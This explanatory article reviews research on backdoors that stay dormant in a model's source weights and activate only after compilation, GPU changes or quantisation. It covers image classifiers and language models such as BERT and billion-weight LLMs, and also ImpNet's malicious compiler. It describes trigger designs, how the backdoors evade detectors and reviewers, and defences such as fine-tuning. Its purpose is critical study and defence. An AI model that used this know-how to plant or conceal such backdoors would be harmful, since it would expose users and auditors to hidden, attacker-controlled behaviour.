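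A compiled model can also differ from its source because of a bug. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) covers 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from the year to April 2025, of which 138 concerned torch.compile. Wrong output was the second most common symptom among those, and one such bug stopped the language model OLMo from training properly. Developers can fix a bug like that, but rounding differences are harder to remove because they come from the same rearrangements that make compiled models fast.

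### How a tiny difference can change a label

A difference of a ten-millionth usually stays tiny as it passes through a network, but it can matter when a value is very close to a threshold. Suppose the next layer in the example subtracts 1.19999993 from the result and applies the ReLU threshold. The source model gets 0 and the compiled model gets 0.00000012. If a later layer multiplies this by 10 million, the source model still has 0 but the compiled model has about 1.2, a difference large enough to easily change what the rest of the network computes.

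Chen and colleagues train a model so that a value crosses such a threshold in only one of four situations:

| | Source model | Compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | Below the threshold, correct label | Below the threshold, correct label |
| Image with the trigger | Below the threshold, correct label | Above the threshold, attacker's label |

The trigger brings the value close to the threshold, and the compiler's rounding pushes it over. The later layers are trained to output the attacker's label whenever the value crosses the threshold. The backdoor is therefore in the weights from the start, but the source model almost never activates it. The attacker needs a copy of the compiler to prepare the weights, and the main compilers are public.

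The researchers also tried leaving out the step that sets the threshold. The trigger then worked on about 66 per cent of images both before and after compilation, so it was an ordinary backdoor that a test of the source model could expose. This is good evidence that the threshold hides the backdoor until compilation.

### Results on six image classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six image classifiers with between 0.65 million and 21 million weights. They used torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU, which gives 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware. The trigger was a small patch in the top-left corner of the image. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label.

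| Labels the model can choose from | Expected by chance | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

On ordinary images, the compiled model gave the same label as its source at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The attack reduced accuracy slightly, at worst from 93.0 to 90.1 per cent for a model called VGG16. Someone with a clean copy might notice the drop, but a user who downloads only the attacker's version has nothing to compare it with.

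Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse and STRIP, described earlier, plus SCAn and MM-BD) gave the uncompiled models scores close to those of clean models. All four gave clearly more suspicious scores to models with BELT, an existing backdoor that works without compilation, so they can detect at least one kind of backdoor.

This is a problem for anyone who scans a model and then compiles it, but it is little evidence of how the detectors would perform on the compiled version. The researchers report detector scores only for models before compilation, when the trigger has no effect. STRIP needs only the model's outputs, so testing it on the compiled models would have been useful.

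The attack also succeeded 100 per cent of the time with two other compilers, Nvidia's TensorRT and one based on MLIR. It worked on the language models BERT and RoBERTa as well, where the trigger was an innocent-looking comment added to the text. Before compilation, the comment had no more effect than it did on clean models, but afterwards it produced the attacker's answer 99 per cent of the time.

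### What if the user picks a different compiler?

An attacker may not know how a victim will compile the model, so Chen and colleagues prepared models for one combination of compiler and processor and tested them on the others. One model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU had a 100 per cent success rate in all six settings, while others worked in only some of them. Backdoors were more likely to carry over to CPUs than to GPUs.

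An attacker can also confine the backdoor to one setting on purpose. The researchers did this for torch.compile on a GPU:

| Compiler | Success on GPU | Success on CPU |
|---|---|---|
| torch.compile | 99.79% | 10.80% |
| TVM | 10.79% | 10.80% |
| ONNX Runtime | 10.80% | 10.80% |

The model chooses from 10 labels, so the five lower figures are close to chance. A reviewer could compile this model with torch.compile on a laptop's CPU, test it with the actual trigger, and still find nothing wrong. Testing a compiled version helps only if the compiler and processor match those in deployment.

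The defence they tested was fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more before using it. This changes the weights and tends to disrupt the precise arrangement around the threshold.

| Model | Clean model | With the backdoor | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, 10 labels | 9.95% | 100% | 24.43% |
| VGG16, 10 labels | 9.95% | 100% | 18.39% |
| ResNet18, 100 labels | 1.10% | 99.99% | 4.78% |

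Some of the remaining success is chance, but the trigger still adds about 14, 8 and 4 percentage points respectively over the clean model's rate. Fine-tuning therefore removes most of the backdoor, but what is left might be enough for an attacker who can try several times. Fine-tuning also requires labelled data and computing time, which many people download a finished model to avoid.

### Do popular models contain natural triggers?

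The claim about untampered models comes from a separate experiment. Chen and colleagues took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft image classifier with about 230 million downloads, and compiled them with torch.compile on a GPU. They then looked for inputs that would change label, in three steps:

1. They started from an ordinary photograph and adjusted it until the source model's two highest scores were almost equal.
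2. They checked whether the compiled model chose a different label from the source model.
3. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, and continued for as long as the label still changed at least 80 per cent of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger.

This worked for 31 of the 100 models. The researchers describe it as a significant security risk, given how many people use these models.

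The first step makes the result much less surprising, because when two scores are almost equal, nearly any disturbance can reverse their order, such as a different GPU or a slightly brighter pixel. Every image classifier has borderline cases like this. Consistent with this, the researchers still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers from 1,000 inputs after fine-tuning three of their own models.

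The triggers are also very large. In one example, the researchers replaced 25,373 pixels with random values and kept the rest as the trigger. If the image was 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such models, the trigger covered almost half of it. The search doesn't target a particular wrong label, so the compiled model outputs the other of two labels to which the source model assigned about equal probability. Someone who controls half the pixels in an image has easier ways to fool a classifier, and most of those don't depend on compilation.

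In four cases out of five, the near-tie apparently survived random changes to thousands of pixels. This is puzzling because such changes would ordinarily shift a model's scores by far more than a rounding error. An independent attempt to reproduce this would be valuable.

Compilation occasionally changes the label of an ordinary image. In the main experiments, an untampered ResNet34 gave a different label after compilation on about 6 in 10,000 test images, though its accuracy changed by only 0.01 percentage points. That rate seems too high for the rounding differences the researchers report, which are less than a millionth. Differences that small can change a label only when the top scores are almost tied, which should happen on fewer than 6 in 10,000 images. Some of the reported differences, around 10⁻¹¹, are also too small for 32-bit scores near 1, where neighbouring numbers are roughly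 10⁻⁷ apart. The paper reports the differences as logarithms. If these are natural logarithms rather than base 10, the largest difference would be about 0.002, which would fit the label changes better. The attack results don't depend on which figure is right, because the researchers measured them directly.

The experiment shows that a determined search can find images on which a popular model and its compiled version disagree, but not that these models contain anything like a usable backdoor.

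### Follow-up work in 2026

The paper on compiler backdoors won a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*. No other group appears to have published an attempt to repeat its experiments. But two other teams have built related attacks with their own methods, which supports the basic claim that an attacker can use rounding to switch on hidden behaviour.

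Möller and colleagues used the type of GPU instead of the compiler. They altered three image classifiers so that a chosen image would get one label on one GPU and a different label on another. With 32-bit numbers, this worked at least 94 per cent of the time for almost every pair of the five GPU setups they tested. The exception was two setups that used the same chip, one of them through a virtualisation layer. They produced bit-for-bit identical results for the ResNet model. The attack never worked on that pair, as one would expect if it depends entirely on rounding.

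These backdoors are less flexible than a patch that works on any image, because the attacker has to choose the target images in advance. The success rate stayed above 50 per cent for up to four target images per model and then fell. A single step of fine-tuning left at most 6 per cent of the backdoors working. Changing the number of images processed together was an unreliable defence, since it disabled some backdoors and barely affected others.

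Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, extended the idea to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their trigger is a fixed word in the prompt, and it is meant to work only after someone has switched on a standard method for speeding up the model. They tried three such methods:

| Method | What it changes | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
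| Inductor, torch.compile's usual compiler | Fuses and rearranges operations | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | Mainly how the GPU schedules its work | 61.7% |
| 8-bit quantisation | Stores numbers with fewer bits | 95.4% |

The attack worked better with methods that disturb the arithmetic more. The backdoor in models prepared for Inductor also partly worked in vLLM, with an average success rate of 55.3 per cent.

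The backdoors were less well hidden than in the image experiments. Before compilation, the models gave the right answer to about 89 per cent of prompts containing the trigger, so a reviewer who knew the trigger would see some wrong answers. Every task also had only two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", which makes a high success rate easier. On the medical questions, one of the small models gave the attacker's answer to every prompt containing the trigger before anyone had altered it. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment once, with 80 test examples per task, and don't report how much the results vary between runs.

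They tested three defences against the Inductor version. Adding noise to the input reduced the attack's average success rate from 85 to 47 per cent, but hardly helped with one of the models. Fine-tuning the later layers on trusted data reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less on every model. That is stronger than the partial protection in the earlier image experiments, though the attacks and models were too different for a direct comparison.

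The third defence was to run the model at higher numerical precision. The source and compiled versions then agreed, but unexpectedly, both gave the attacker's answer on 77 per cent of prompts with the trigger. Higher precision would therefore be a poor fix, though it could help a reviewer who knows the trigger, because the source model now misbehaves too.

Quantisation changes numbers much more than ordinary compilation does, so attackers have more room to hide dormant behaviour in a model that will later be quantised. *AGENTQ* (2026) reports a test in which a language model with access to software tools received an ordinary request to calculate the return on an investment. At 16-bit precision, the model called the right tool and stopped in all ten runs. After quantisation to a 4-bit format, it called the right tool and then an unwanted one in all ten runs. Quantisation itself triggered the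 unwanted call, without a trigger phrase. The contrast between the two formats is clear, although ten runs are not much more informative than one because the test used a setting that makes the model's output nearly repeatable.

### When the compiler itself is malicious

In ImpNet, described earlier, Clifford and colleagues altered TVM so that the compiler itself adds the backdoor. Rounding plays no part.

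Besides the image trigger, the researchers made one for a text classifier that flags harmful content. The trigger depends on the number of words or word fragments between one "and" and the next, so a skilled writer could work it into a natural-sounding passage. The same backdoor responds to blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many fonts and can be added to any existing text. The researchers searched Wikipedia for the pattern and found no matches.

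The text trigger is still much easier to guess than the image trigger. By the paper's estimate, it has 9⁷ possible patterns, or about 4.8 million, compared with 2³⁰⁰ for the image trigger. A defender who already knew this style of trigger could try all the text patterns in about 80 minutes at a thousand texts per second.

Clifford and colleagues argue that a backdoor like theirs can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts it. They reason that earlier checks would miss it because the model's training data, source code and weights don't yet contain it. After compilation, it is hard to find in the machine code because it is a small part of a very large program, and tests that compare outputs are unlikely to include the trigger. That leaves the compiler's own source code, which a reviewer would have to read line by line. Automatic tools mostly look for faults such as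 memory errors, and the code that inserts the backdoor has none.

They found weaknesses in two possible ways around this:

- **Running the model twice, once with slight noise added to the input.** The noise should break the trigger, so two completely different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computing cost, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.
- **Compiling each layer separately.** The compiler then never sees both the model's input and its final output, so it can't directly connect them. But the added code could copy the trigger from one layer to the next.

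The argument is persuasive for a model compiled entirely into machine code. TVM can also leave the top level of the graph readable and have a separate program execute it when the model runs. The researchers chose the machine-code mode partly because it makes the original graph much harder to reconstruct. A reviewer who insisted on the readable form would have a better chance of spotting the operations the compiler had added. The attacker could respond by hiding the backdoor inside the code for individual operations.

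The argument also doesn't apply well to backdoors that depend on rounding. The attacker inserts them during training, but the detectors Chen and colleagues ran at that stage found nothing unusual. The table compares the two attacks.

| | Rounding backdoor | ImpNet |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Unmodified | Altered by the attacker |
| Weights | Prepared by the attacker | Can be clean |
| Source model | Contains an inactive backdoor | Contains no backdoor |
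| Using a different, honest compiler | May or may not activate it | Avoids it |
| Retraining the model | Removes much of it | Has no effect if the same compiler is used again |
| Reading the compiler's source code | Reveals nothing wrong | Can reveal it |

Clifford and colleagues urge people who use safety-critical models to reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. They argue more broadly in a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, that users need to know the provenance of the whole chain, including the compiler. Following this advice would protect users well against ImpNet but less well against a rounding backdoor, because someone could still activate the backdoor by compiling the model with a carefully audited, open-source compiler and keeping an accurate record of every step. The record would show where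 the weights came from, but that helps only if the user has a reason to distrust the supplier.
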